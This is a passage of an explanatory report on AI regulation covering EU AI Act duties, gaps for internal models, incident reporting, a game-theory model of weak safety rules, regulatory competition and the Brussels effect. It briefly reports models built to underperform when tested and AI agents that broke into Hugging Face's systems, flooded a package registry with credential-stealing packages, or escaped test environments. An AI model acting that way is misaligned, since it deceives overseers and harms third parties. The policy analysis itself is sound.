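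A model's capabilities can also put it in the heavier category, which gives developers a reason to understate them in testing. A developer might report only the tests on which its model looks unremarkable, or design the model to perform worse when tested. Volkswagen similarly used software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests. Developers often have a commercial reason to disclose capabilities, since they cannot easily advertise a capability to customers while hiding it from the regulator. This reason does not apply to internal models, which are not advertised. Yew and colleagues recommend independent risk assessments and better guidance on which tests measure real capability.

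#### Providers and deployers

The provider of a high-risk system has far more duties than the deployer. Under Article 25, those duties can pass to another company that substantially modifies the system or changes its intended purpose. Both companies can exploit this rule. A provider might define its product's purpose narrowly, for example by excluding hiring in its terms of use while knowing that many customers will use the product to rank job applicants. A customer that did so would then become the provider and be responsible for a system without having seen how it was trained. Under Article 25(2), as adopted in 2024, a first provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses does not have to hand over its documentation.

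A deployer has the opposite interest, which is to change the system without "substantially" modifying it. It might steer the model with carefully written instructions instead of fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples). Either method can change the system's behaviour just as much. Yew and colleagues found a similar dispute over responsibility in data protection. When students asked Microsoft for information about their data, the company argued that their school was responsible.

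For general-purpose models, the July 2025 guidelines replaced some of this vagueness with a numerical threshold. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold is very generous. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards and usually uses a tiny fraction of the original compute, so a company could drastically change a model's behaviour without taking on any of a model provider's duties.

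### Models that developers use but never sell

A developer can openly avoid some duties by keeping a model for its own staff. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that providers' duties to report serious incidents begin when they place a model on the EU market. The Institute for Law & AI says it is less clear whether the EU AI Act covers models that are still in development or used only internally, though it sees arguments for reading the Act more broadly than its literal text suggests.

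One argument for applying the EU AI Act to unreleased models is that a developer that intends to sell a model in the EU must comply from the start of development, and only enforcement has to wait for the launch. Another is based on recital 97, which excludes a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that a model that is essential to a commercial service might be covered. Both arguments are hardest to apply to a research model that the developer never means to release.

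The July breach at Hugging Face involved a model of this type. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it did not intend to release. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI thinks Sol's involvement was probably the more natural legal ground for that report, which then had to cover the internal model as well. If the internal model had acted alone, it could not have triggered the duty to report.

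The Act's definition of a serious incident may be too narrow even for a model on the market. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so a break-in that damages only data might not count. The Commission's 2025 guidelines extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches, and the Code of Practice has a similar provision. The code's incident commitments also cover a model's whole lifecycle, including before release, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But neither the guidelines nor the code binds companies that have not signed up.

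OpenAI has signed the code, but it did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded the Ruby programming language's package registry with hundreds of packages, some designed to steal users' credentials. The Institute for Law & AI suspects that the legal uncertainty was part of the reason.

California's S.B. 53 is clearer on internal use, because it requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. However, a developer only has to summarise the assessments it chooses to make, so a developer that assesses its risks less closely will disclose less. The law also sets a high threshold for reporting incidents. A developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control over the model, only if it causes death or bodily injury. An AI agent that escapes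 its test environment and attacks another company's computers will often fall below that threshold. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) cites the July breach as proof that requirements to share such information need to improve. In an executive order, the governor has since asked state agencies to recommend a wider definition that would cover such loss-of-control incidents.

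The internal-use gap would matter most for a developer that kept its strongest model inside the company and sold smaller models distilled from it. The smaller models would be subject to the rules for models of their size. The strongest model would write code, run experiments and connect to outside networks, but few of the duties for models on the market would apply to it.

### How a weak minimum can make a product less safe

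Lawmakers can also put safety duties in the wrong place, even when companies don't move around the law. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), since published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, uses game theory to show how a weak rule on the company that adapts a general model for hospitals or banks can make the product less safe than no rule at all. Regulating that company can seem reasonable because it knows how people will use the product.

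In their model, a regulator first announces minimum safety levels for a general developer, a specialist, or both. The two companies agree how to share the revenue. The general developer then builds its model to a safety level β₀, and the specialist adapts it and raises the level to β₁. In the simplest version, where safety is the only thing that either company can improve, their profits are:

- General developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
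- Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue that each unit of final safety brings in, δ is the general developer's share of it, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work. Costs grow with the square of the safety added, so each further improvement costs more than the last. The specialist pays only for the safety it adds itself. Either company can also decline to take part, which leaves both with nothing.

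#### A worked example

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, and the companies split the revenue equally. With no rule, the specialist does best by adding 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives, because any further safety work would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. The general developer can predict this, and it also does best by choosing 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each company earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25², or 0.1875.

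Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist, and nobody else, to reach at least 0.4. That looks harmless, since the companies were already at 0.5. But the general developer can now consider doing no safety work at all:

1. If it invests nothing, the specialist has to raise safety from 0 to 0.4 on its own.
2. The specialist would still earn 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.4² = 0.04, which is better than leaving the market, so it complies.
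3. The general developer would receive 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and have no costs. That is more than the 0.1875 it earned before.
4. It therefore invests nothing, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

This strategy works only because the legal minimum guarantees that the specialist will do the work. Without that minimum, the specialist would have added only 0.25, and the general developer would have earned 0.125.

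The table applies the same functions to several rules. The last row shows Laufer and colleagues' own example of a rule that helps both companies.

| Minimum required | Level the general developer reaches | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| General developer 0.1, specialist 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
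| General developer 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Specialist 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| General developer 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With adequate minimums on both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they did with no rule. A simple promise could not have achieved this, but the rule makes each company's commitment credible to the other. Without it, once the general developer had invested 0.5, the specialist would have earned most by adding only 0.25, for a total of 0.75, and the general developer would have earned just 0.125. Knowing this, the general developer would have invested less.

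A token minimum of 0.1 on the general developer does not help. The developer still earns slightly more by cutting back (0.19, compared with an unrounded 0.1875 if it carries on as before), and final safety is again 0.4. A conference abstract of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* accordingly describes the danger as weak rules "imposed predominantly on domain specialists". A strict minimum on the specialist alone raises safety, but in this example it eliminates the specialist's profit, so any extra cost would drive the specialist out of the market.

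#### The assumptions behind the result

Laufer and colleagues proved that, for any division of revenue that gives both companies a share, some minimum below the unregulated safety level will backfire. They also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which the companies choose performance as well as safety, and found the same effect when the minimum was just below the unregulated level and fell mostly on the specialist.

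The size of the effect depends heavily on how the companies split revenue. The example above fixes the split at one half, but in the full model the companies negotiate it after the regulator announces the rule. With a specialist-only minimum of 0.4, they could cut the general developer's share to 39%. The general developer would then earn slightly more by continuing its safety work (0.157) than by stopping (0.156). Safety would stay at 0.5, and the companies' combined profit would be 0.37 instead of 0.24. In the paper's own proof, which uses a negotiated split, a minimum of 0.49 lowers safety only from 0.50 to 0.49. The larger drop in the example is more plausible where a big developer sells to thousands of specialists on standard terms, without renegotiating with each one.

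The model also treats safety as one quantity that either company can supply. That is true of some safety work, such as filtering out abusive language, which a specialist can do if the general developer does not. But a specialist may be unable to find or repair a weakness hidden in the AI model it bought, as Laufer himself notes in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* If the general developer knew that no specialist could meet the minimum without its help, it could not profit by doing nothing.

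Two further assumptions make the result more likely. The first is that safer products bring in more revenue, so the companies would do some safety work even without a rule. If customers did not pay for safety, unregulated companies would do no safety work, and a minimum standard could not reduce it. The second is that the regulator detects and punishes every breach. A general developer that doubted this could not rely on the specialist to make up for its own cuts, so an unenforced rule would not produce this effect. Laufer stresses that the model does not measure any existing law.

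The EU places duties on both kinds of company, but not every product is covered by both sets. Under the Act, the provider of a general-purpose model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations normally does not have to assess or reduce systemic risks. From December 2027, a company that builds hiring software on such a model will have to meet the high-risk requirements largely by itself. A developer that keeps its model just under the threshold could therefore leave the specialist with nearly all the safety duties, the arrangement that backfires in the game. Whether it would backfire in practice depends on how the EU's requirements compare with what the two companies would have done anyway.

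## Whether competition between governments lowers safety standards

A race to the bottom happens when governments lower their standards one after another to attract or keep an industry. The argument that AI will start such a race has four premises: safety rules are costly, companies can move AI work to places with lighter rules, governments want that work, and governments compete for it by lowering their standards.

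Competition lowers standards in this way only if all four premises hold. If rules cost companies little, or if companies have the same duties wherever they operate, a government gains nothing by weakening its law. There is strong evidence that governments want AI work, but the evidence for the other three premises is mixed. Under some conditions, competition raises standards.

### A game between two countries

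Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose strict or lax safety rules for AI. The numbers below are invented and represent how well each government does on everything it cares about, including investment, national security and the safety of its residents. A's result comes first in each pair.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is lax** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

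If country B is strict, country A gets a payoff of 3 by being strict too, but 4 by being lax, because companies and investment move there from B. If B is lax, A gets 1 by being strict and 2 by being lax. Lax rules are therefore A's better choice whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both countries end up with 2, although they would each have had 3 under strict rules. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to stay strict does not solve it, since each country would gain by breaking the promise.

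Now suppose that companies from a lax country lose access to a strict country's market, which costs the lax country 2.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A is lax** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is strict, A now does better by matching it (3) than by undercutting it (2). If B is lax, A has no strict market to lose, so it still does better by being lax (2) than by being strict (1). The outcome is stable whether both countries are strict or both are lax, because neither can gain by changing its rules alone.

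Which of the two outcomes they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Let q be A's estimate of the probability that B will be strict, and let P be the loss from being shut out of a strict market. A's average payoff is 1 + 2q with strict rules and 2 + (2 − P)q with lax rules, so strict rules are better when q is greater than 1/P. If P is 2, A has to think B is more likely than not to be strict. If P is 4, a probability just over a quarter is enough. If P is less than 1, lax rules are better for A even if it is certain that B will be strict, so a strict country with a small market cannot stop others from undercutting it.

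The order of moves also matters. If A adopts strict rules first and B can see this, B does best by following, and both get 3. If B could undercut A without losing market access, it would do so, and A would get 1. A large market that legislates early can therefore set other countries' expectations, while a small one that does so mostly exposes itself to being undercut.

Even without the threat of losing a market, governments might avoid cutting standards because they deal with each other for years. Suppose B responds to any cut in A's standards by relaxing its own from the next year on. A would gain 1 in the first year (4 instead of 3) and lose 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3), so a patient government would leave its standards alone. But B has to notice the cut, which is difficult if A keeps its statute and quietly stops enforcing it. A also has to care about the later years, and a government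 that expects AI to decide the balance of power within two years may think the first year's gain outweighs all the later losses.

These numbers don't include harm to third countries. If two countries with lax safety standards produce AI systems that criminals use against people elsewhere, a result of 2 for each overstates how well the world has done.

### What safety rules cost and what a lead is worth

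In the first table, undercutting a strict country scores 4 because strict rules slow companies down and a country gains by getting ahead. OpenAI (2025) made both claims in its March 2025 proposals for the US government's AI Action Plan. It wrote that America's lead over China was narrow and shrinking, and that China benefits from "regulatory arbitrage being created by individual American states". It argued that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones and could impose burdensome requirements. OpenAI counted 781 AI-related bills in the states that year. It asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would exempt participating companies from state rules on the security of frontier models.

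Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, rejects this reasoning in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He reads OpenAI as warning that AI development will move to places with minimal oversight, but the passage he cites is about an advantage that China gains without any company moving. His main argument, which doesn't depend on that reading, is about a widespread belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, regulation slows development noticeably, and getting ahead adds more to a country's security than hurried deployment takes away.

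Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index on whether a lead in AI lasts. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, the best US model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had roughly ten times China's computing infrastructure for AI and nearly twelve times its private investment. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 within a year. Part of that convergence is probably because the test can't separate two models that both answer most questions correctly.

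His evidence on how much regulation slows companies comes mostly from other fields:

- After a 1992 law let the US Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees for reviewing their drugs, the median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 in recent years.
- Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox", a scheme in which companies test new products under supervision. It cut the average time to authorisation by 40%, and companies that completed their tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers.
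- IBM reports that common standards for recording where data came from cut the time it needs to clear outside data for use by 58%.

These examples show that a well-funded regulator with clear procedures can work quickly, but not that safety duties cost little. Companies are selected for the sandbox, so its graduates may have been stronger from the start, and IBM is reporting on its own programme. Abiri also presents, as early evidence from AI regulation, a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. He accepts that badly designed rules do harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law passed after the financial crisis, raised costs in the sector by more than $50 billion a year, and 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs.

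Abiri's argument in effect changes the payoffs in the first table. If rivals catch up within months, the payoff for undercutting a strict country might fall from 4 to 2.5, below the 3 for staying strict. If good rules barely slow companies down, the payoff for being strict against a lax rival might rise from 1 to 2.5, above the 2 for being lax too. With both changes, strict rules are the better choice whatever the other country does. With only the first, each country's better choice again depends on what it expects the other to do, as it does when market access is at stake.

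OpenAI's best reply would be that a narrow gap makes delay more damaging, because a country that is a few months ahead can lose its lead through a single slow approval. Abiri's own example of strict Chinese rules supports this: Baidu had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months during a security assessment. That is a long delay if leads last only months, although he adds that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks. A short lead might also be valuable if a government could use it at once, for example to find and repair weaknesses in its own networks before others could exploit them. Abiri accepts that the answer depends on what a country can gain from a temporary lead.

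The best reply to OpenAI is that unequal enforcement is a reason to enforce the rules against foreign sellers, and only a weak reason to drop them for everyone. A state that can fine any company selling to its residents puts American and Chinese sellers under similar duties. OpenAI's complaint is strongest for open-weight models, such as those from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, because people can download them without the developer selling anything in the state. But lighter duties for American companies wouldn't make those models safer, so the proposal would help OpenAI compete without reducing the danger the state laws were meant to address.

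### How easily AI work moves

When the UK government was deciding whether AI developers should need permission to train on copyrighted works, OpenAI warned in its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) that investment in AI infrastructure will flow to jurisdictions whose rules encourage AI development, and that researchers will follow it. The government had already said in its consultation that leading developers train their models outside Britain, where copyright rules are clearer or more permissive. Even London-based Stability AI says it does all its training abroad, according to *Permission to learn*, a paper from the British think tank Onward.

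Copyright law is unusually easy to escape by training abroad because it applies where the copying takes place. A safety rule that applies wherever a product is sold gives developers no such reason to move. The British examples also do not isolate the effect of copyright, since the countries where developers train may have cheaper electricity, more chips or more investors. Abiri quotes Anthropic's warning that US developers might have to relocate overseas, but Anthropic attributed this to a shortage of energy.

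The consultation also illustrates that training runs move much more easily than staff. OpenAI wrote that it had chosen Britain for its first office abroad, in 2023, partly for the country's researchers and engineers. The government added that small British firms that cannot train overseas are at a disadvantage, so even within one industry some firms can move more easily than others.

#### Evidence from banking

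Economists have measured this kind of movement in banking, where the data are much better. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, Houston, Lin and Ma (2011) studied lending and other investment by banks from 26 countries into 120 countries between 1996 and 2007. They compared the yearly growth in the claims that one country's banks held on another country with the results of three worldwide surveys of banking regulation. Their main analysis used about 14,000 observations and controlled for national income, population, distance, a common language and lasting differences between countries.

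Money moved towards countries with lighter bank regulation. Other things being equal, inflows to the countries with the fewest restrictions on what banks may do grew 2.25 percentage points faster a year than inflows to those with the most. This is a large difference, since the average growth rate was 2.89%. Stricter capital rules, which set how much of a bank's funding must come from its owners, also pushed money out of a country and discouraged inflows. In a separate analysis of 301 large banks, those from strictly regulated countries were more likely to open subsidiaries in countries with lighter rules.

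Lax rules attracted much less money to countries with weak legal systems. The effect was stronger for countries that were developed, protected property and lenders well, or had lenders that shared credit information. In the analysis of inflows alone, one standard deviation more protection for lenders (roughly a typical difference between countries) was associated with inflow growth about 6 percentage points higher, and one standard deviation more financial transparency with growth 1.23 points lower. A country that wanted foreign banks would therefore have gained more from reliable courts and creditor protection than from dropping disclosure rules. The same may be true of AI laboratories, which also need enforceable contracts and protection for their property.

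Houston and colleagues recognised that governments could instead be changing their rules in response to capital flows. To test this, they predicted each country's banking rules from characteristics such as latitude and ethnic diversity, which capital flows cannot change, and found the same pattern. This reduces the doubt but does not remove it, because latitude might affect lending in other ways, such as through trade.

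Another result in the same study counts against a race to the bottom. While banks were moving money to countries with lighter rules, most countries were tightening their restrictions on what banks may do, although some, including Mexico and Belgium, loosened theirs.

Takeovers follow a similar pattern. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, Karolyi and Taboada (2015) studied 916 cross-border bank deals announced between 1995 and 2012 and found that buyers tended to come from countries with stronger regulation than the home countries of the banks they bought. In a later article for LSE Business Review, Karolyi concluded that some forms of regulatory arbitrage may not be a cause for concern. For instance, a strictly regulated buyer might bring better management to a weak bank.

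#### Evidence from shipping

Ships can change jurisdiction even more easily than money. A ship sails under the flag of the country that registers it, and that country is mainly responsible for enforcing safety and labour rules on board. Many countries require some local connection, but open registries such as those of Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which critics call "flags of convenience", accept owners from almost anywhere. An owner can therefore choose a lenient flag without changing the ship, its cargo or its route. Registries earn fees from each ship, while an oil spill usually damages another country's coast, so a small country has good reason to compete on leniency.

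Even so, competition has not eliminated safety standards at sea. Owners need a flag that insurers, customers and foreign ports will accept, and port inspections of visiting ships raise costs for owners who use a flag with a bad reputation. Some of the largest open registries now have good safety records. The shipping evidence is historical and lacks the statistical controls of the banking studies, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from inspections and how much from international treaties or better technology.

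AI companies fall somewhere between banking and shipping. Sending a training run to a foreign data centre is a little like making a loan abroad, while naming a foreign subsidiary as a model's provider is closer to changing a ship's flag.

### Whether governments respond by lowering standards

Governments clearly want AI companies. In January 2025, a US executive order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. That April, Xi Jinping told the Chinese leadership to master core technologies such as advanced chips, and the European Commission announced that it wanted the EU to become a global leader in AI.

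It is harder to show that this ambition lowers safety standards. Abiri offers some support from the United States and China. In the United States, the January order replaced an earlier one that had included safety measures, and in May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. In China, the final version of the Interim Measures dropped the draft's general licensing requirement and its demand for accuracy. Abiri also reports that the UK delayed an AI bill partly because ministers worried about scaring off investors.

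Each case has another possible explanation. The Chinese accuracy requirement was unrealistic, so the authorities might have dropped it even without foreign competition, and they kept the security assessments and the rules on content. American companies lobbied for lighter rules at home, and a government can give in to its own industry while using China as a justification. The ten-year ban never became law, and California and New York later passed acts on frontier models. South Korea also adopted binding duties, although it wants a strong AI industry. If competition for investment reliably drove standards down, we would expect fewer governments to have added duties during these years.

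However, a count of new laws can miss part of the effect. Competition may keep a government from proposing a rule, or lead it to choose a higher compute threshold, a longer grace period or a smaller fine than it otherwise would. Standards would then rise more slowly than the risks, even if no government repealed a law. Nobody can observe the laws that governments would have passed without this pressure, so the size of the effect is largely guesswork.

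A weakened rule is part of a race to the bottom only if the government was responding to another jurisdiction. Signs of this might include a minister citing a rival's lighter law, a company threatening to leave, or a neighbour weakening its own rules shortly before. None of these is conclusive, but without any of them, the government could simply have been correcting a flawed rule.

### When strict rules spread instead

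The Brussels effect raises standards instead. It occurs when companies apply a large market's strict rules worldwide because making separate versions would cost more. According to Anu Bradford, the Columbia University law professor who named the effect, a jurisdiction can produce it if it has a large market, the capacity to regulate, and a preference for strict rules. The rules must also cover products that companies can't cheaply make in separate versions, and their target must be unable to move elsewhere to escape them. Bradford has consumer markets in mind, because companies can't move Europe's consumers elsewhere the way a bank can move its capital.

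In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) adapted these conditions and applied them to the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. They distinguished a de facto effect, in which companies change the products they sell outside the EU, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws. They tentatively expected parts of the Act to produce both effects. The table compares their judgement with the situation in December 2026.

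| Condition | Judgement in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A large market that multinational companies serve | Met | Leading developers still sell in the EU, though some have withheld or delayed products |
| Stricter rules than elsewhere | Likely | Met for general-purpose models; the high-risk duties do not yet apply |
| Capacity to write and enforce good rules | High | The AI Office can now enforce the model rules but has so far mainly asked for information |
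| Customers who keep buying if compliance raises prices or lowers quality | Likely for some products | Largely untested until the high-risk duties start |
| High cost of separate versions | Likely for some products | High for duties on training and testing, low for labels and single features |

Some EU duties might spread while others stay in Europe, because some make it more expensive than others to maintain separate versions of a product. Suppose a company would have to spend 30 million a year to maintain a second, non-compliant version for the rest of the world, while selling the compliant version everywhere would cost it 10 million a year in lost sales and extra work. It will sell the compliant version everywhere. But if the EU only requires a label, and software can show that label to European users alone, a second version costs almost nothing. The company will probably drop the label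 elsewhere unless customers want it. Siegmann and Anderljung saw a modest chance that labels for AI-generated content would spread anyway, because removing them could look dishonest.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected the strongest effect among large US technology companies with high-risk systems, which they estimated at 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They thought companies would probably sell one version worldwide of medical devices and some software for managing workers, but were less likely to do so for credit scoring and many government uses, where markets tend to be regional. The EU has since postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, so companies have had little reason to redesign these products, and the prediction is still untested.

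The case that EU rules raise safety standards elsewhere looks stronger for general-purpose models than it did in 2022. The original proposal did not class these models as high-risk, though Siegmann and Anderljung foresaw that lawmakers might add duties for them. Training a separate frontier model for Europe would be extremely expensive, so a developer that has tested a model for dangerous capabilities to satisfy the EU has also tested the model it sells in Brazil. Securing the model's weights against theft also protects them wherever the customers are. But a developer can still limit what it offers in Europe, or add safeguards only to the European service, so only some of the EU's duties affect other markets.

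The evidence on copying by governments is mixed. In its March 2025 proposals, OpenAI complained that some US state bills were modelled on the EU's regulation of AI, which suggests that the EU had a real influence. South Korea's duties for "high-impact" uses resemble the EU's high-risk category. However, CSIS traced much of the overlap between laws on frontier models to the same people working on several of them. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung thought China more likely than the United States to follow the EU, and also raised the possibility of a "California effect" on US federal rules. That possibility is at least as relevant now, because California's law applies to leading US developers and Congress has passed no general AI statute.

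Strict rules that spread this way are not necessarily good. If the EU chose a test that measured the wrong capability, companies might run it worldwide and neglect a better test. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore considered the quality of the EU's rules globally important.

### Companies as players in the game

The two-country game treats each government as pursuing its national interest and leaves companies without choices of their own. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, two legal scholars and a computer scientist, add companies as players in *AI regulation* (2025). Their model starts with one jurisdiction and runs through four decisions:

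1. The government decides whether to regulate.
2. If it does, companies comply or evade the rules.
3. If they evade, the government steps up enforcement, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad, or tolerates the evasion.
4. If the government enforces the law, companies can still withdraw from the market.

Four outcomes are possible: no regulation, compliance, partial evasion and withdrawal. Governments and companies each base their decisions partly on what they expect to happen later. A company that expects firm enforcement and needs the market will comply at once. If it doubts that the regulator has the staff to investigate, it may evade the rules, and a government that foresees this may not bother to legislate. The threat of withdrawal also gives companies leverage, but only if they are willing to carry it out. Google, for example, left mainland China rather than comply with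 censorship.

Once several jurisdictions interact, Lancieri and colleagues distinguish four worldwide outcomes:

- **Multiple local regimes.** Countries regulate in their own ways and accept some arbitrage. This works if compliance is cheap and companies lose little by adapting their products.
- **Harmonisation.** Governments reduce their differences through treaties, mutual recognition or coordinated rules, as competition authorities have done for the review of mergers.
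- **Unilateral imposition.** One powerful jurisdiction sets the standard for others, which is the Brussels effect. Apple adopted USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them.
- **Fragmentation.** Countries insist on separate regimes whatever the cost, and companies must build separate products or abandon some markets.

Governments face a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. If they tolerate differences in safety standards, companies can exploit them. If each government enforces its own rules against everyone, it closes those gaps but may force companies to build a different product for each market. A club of countries with similar interests could partly avoid both problems by agreeing on common rules, but countries outside the club could still undercut those rules.

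Lancieri and colleagues also allow for regulatory capture, in which an authority comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. In the two-country game, a captured government may choose lax rules even where strict ones would be better for the country. The threat of losing a foreign market would then work only if it hurt the companies that had captured the government. That is plausible for large exporters, but less so for companies that sell mainly at home.

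The model has no measured payoffs, so it can explain any of the four outcomes after the fact but cannot predict how likely each one is. Lancieri and colleagues based their forecast on the politics of 2025. They thought a Brussels effect unlikely in the short to medium term and expected "strategic fragmentation", in which countries insist on their own rules in areas such as computing power and training data but cooperate where it benefits them.

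Events since then fit this forecast only in part. The US did act alone on a matter of national security when it issued its export order on Mythos and Fable. But the proposed US ban on state regulation, which Lancieri and colleagues cited when it was before Congress, later failed, and the new laws on frontier models have much in common. Their scepticism about a Brussels effect is also compatible with Siegmann and Anderljung's view, because a few EU duties can spread even if the whole regime does not.

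Common rules may also be weak. Lancieri and colleagues see the greatest danger in countries harmonising on terms that companies have written for themselves. Companies would then face a single set of rules, with few differences between countries to exploit. In the two-country game, this is the outcome in which both countries are lax. It is stable even when strict countries can bar companies based in lax countries from their markets, because neither country is strict.

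## What companies and governments have done so far

Only documented cases can show which theory of regulatory competition fits AI. The public record contains many complaints and delayed products, but few cases in which an AI safety rule clearly caused a company to act. The cause of a government's decision is even harder to identify, because ministers usually have several reasons.

### What would count as evidence

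Suppose a country adopts an AI safety law and a developer then launches its next product elsewhere. Three conditions must hold before the decision can be attributed to the law. The company must have changed its conduct after the rule changed or after lawmakers announced the change. The same shift must not appear among similar companies, products or countries outside the rule. Other explanations, such as cheaper electricity abroad, privacy law or competition law, must also be unlikely.

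Economists often make the comparison with a method called difference-in-differences. In a hypothetical example, yearly investment in AI start-ups rises from 10 billion to 13 billion after a group of countries adopts a strict law, while investment in a similar group without such a law rises from 10 billion to 15 billion. If investment in both groups would otherwise have grown equally, the law reduced yearly investment in the first group by 2 billion. Researchers call this condition the parallel-trends assumption and check it by seeing whether investment in the two groups grew at the same rate before the law.

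*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a study of India's new data protection law, whose main provisions start in 2026 and 2027. The study would compare Indian companies with similar ones in countries whose rules did not change, and companies just above the threshold for heavier duties with those just below it. Because the law takes effect as generative AI is spreading through Indian business, the comparison companies need to have had generative AI without the regulation.

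The same problem affects any study of the EU AI Act, which began to apply during a worldwide investment boom. Comparing models just above and below the Act's compute threshold would also provide weak evidence for now, because few models exceed it.

### AI products that reached Europe late or not at all

Lancieri and colleagues wrote in 2025 that companies like Meta and Apple had delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. The researchers gave this as a reason to doubt that the AI Act would set a worldwide standard. But the best-known cases mainly concern laws other than the AI Act.

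| Product | What happened in the EU | Law mainly at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, an assistant | Launch paused in June 2024; arrived in March 2025 | Data protection |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images as well as text | Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold them | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence, Apple's first set of AI features, on iPhones | Arrived in April 2025, six months after the US launch | Digital Markets Act |
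| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Withheld, with no launch date by November 2026 | Digital Markets Act |

Meta paused its assistant after the Irish data protection authority asked it to delay training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The AI Act was not yet in force. A month later, Meta withheld its Llama models from the EU and blamed unpredictable European regulation. It still planned to release them in Britain, which had kept almost the same data protection law after leaving the EU. That suggests Meta was reacting more to how regulators applied the law than to the law itself.

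#### Siri AI

Apple's rebuilt voice assistant, Siri AI, is a better test because Apple withheld it from only some devices. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law for the largest digital platforms. The European Commission explains that Article 6(7) requires these companies to give others access to the same operating-system features that their own services use. Apple objected that any rival assistant could then read messages, make purchases and act inside other apps without adequate protection for users. It proposed offering Siri AI while it introduced an intermediary program called Trusted System Agent over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

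Europeans have been able to use Siri AI on Macs since September. In early November it was still unavailable on their iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches, according to *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*, a German report on Apple's latest test software. The EU's interoperability duty applies to iPhones and iPads but not to Macs. The AI Act and data protection law cover all these devices, so neither explains why Apple treated them differently.

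This comparison shows which law mattered, but not whether that law left Apple any choice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that nothing in the DMA stopped Apple from introducing new products and that the decision was "Apple's alone". According to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, the only thing the Commission had refused was an 18-month exemption from the interoperability duty.

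Apple's earlier conduct partly supports the Commission's account. The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026) cites a March finding by the Free Software Foundation Europe, a campaign group, that none of 56 formal interoperability requests had led Apple to develop a new solution. Apple therefore seems reluctant to open its system even where AI is not involved. Its security argument still has some merit, because researchers have shown that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photographs.

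In April 2026 the Commission consulted on measures that would apply the same duty to Google, requiring it to open Android to rival AI services. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, expected a binding decision by 27 July. If Google can open Android to rivals and keep offering its own assistant on European phones without serious security problems, Apple will find it harder to argue that the duty is unsafe.

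China is probably a clearer example of AI-specific rules keeping a product out. Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* reports that Siri AI will not be available there at all while Apple works through regulatory requirements. That fits the Chinese rules, which apply to generative AI services on any device. In March, Apple Intelligence accidentally went live in China for a short time without approval, which The Next Web says exposed Apple to possible penalties.

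#### Delay as a bargaining tool

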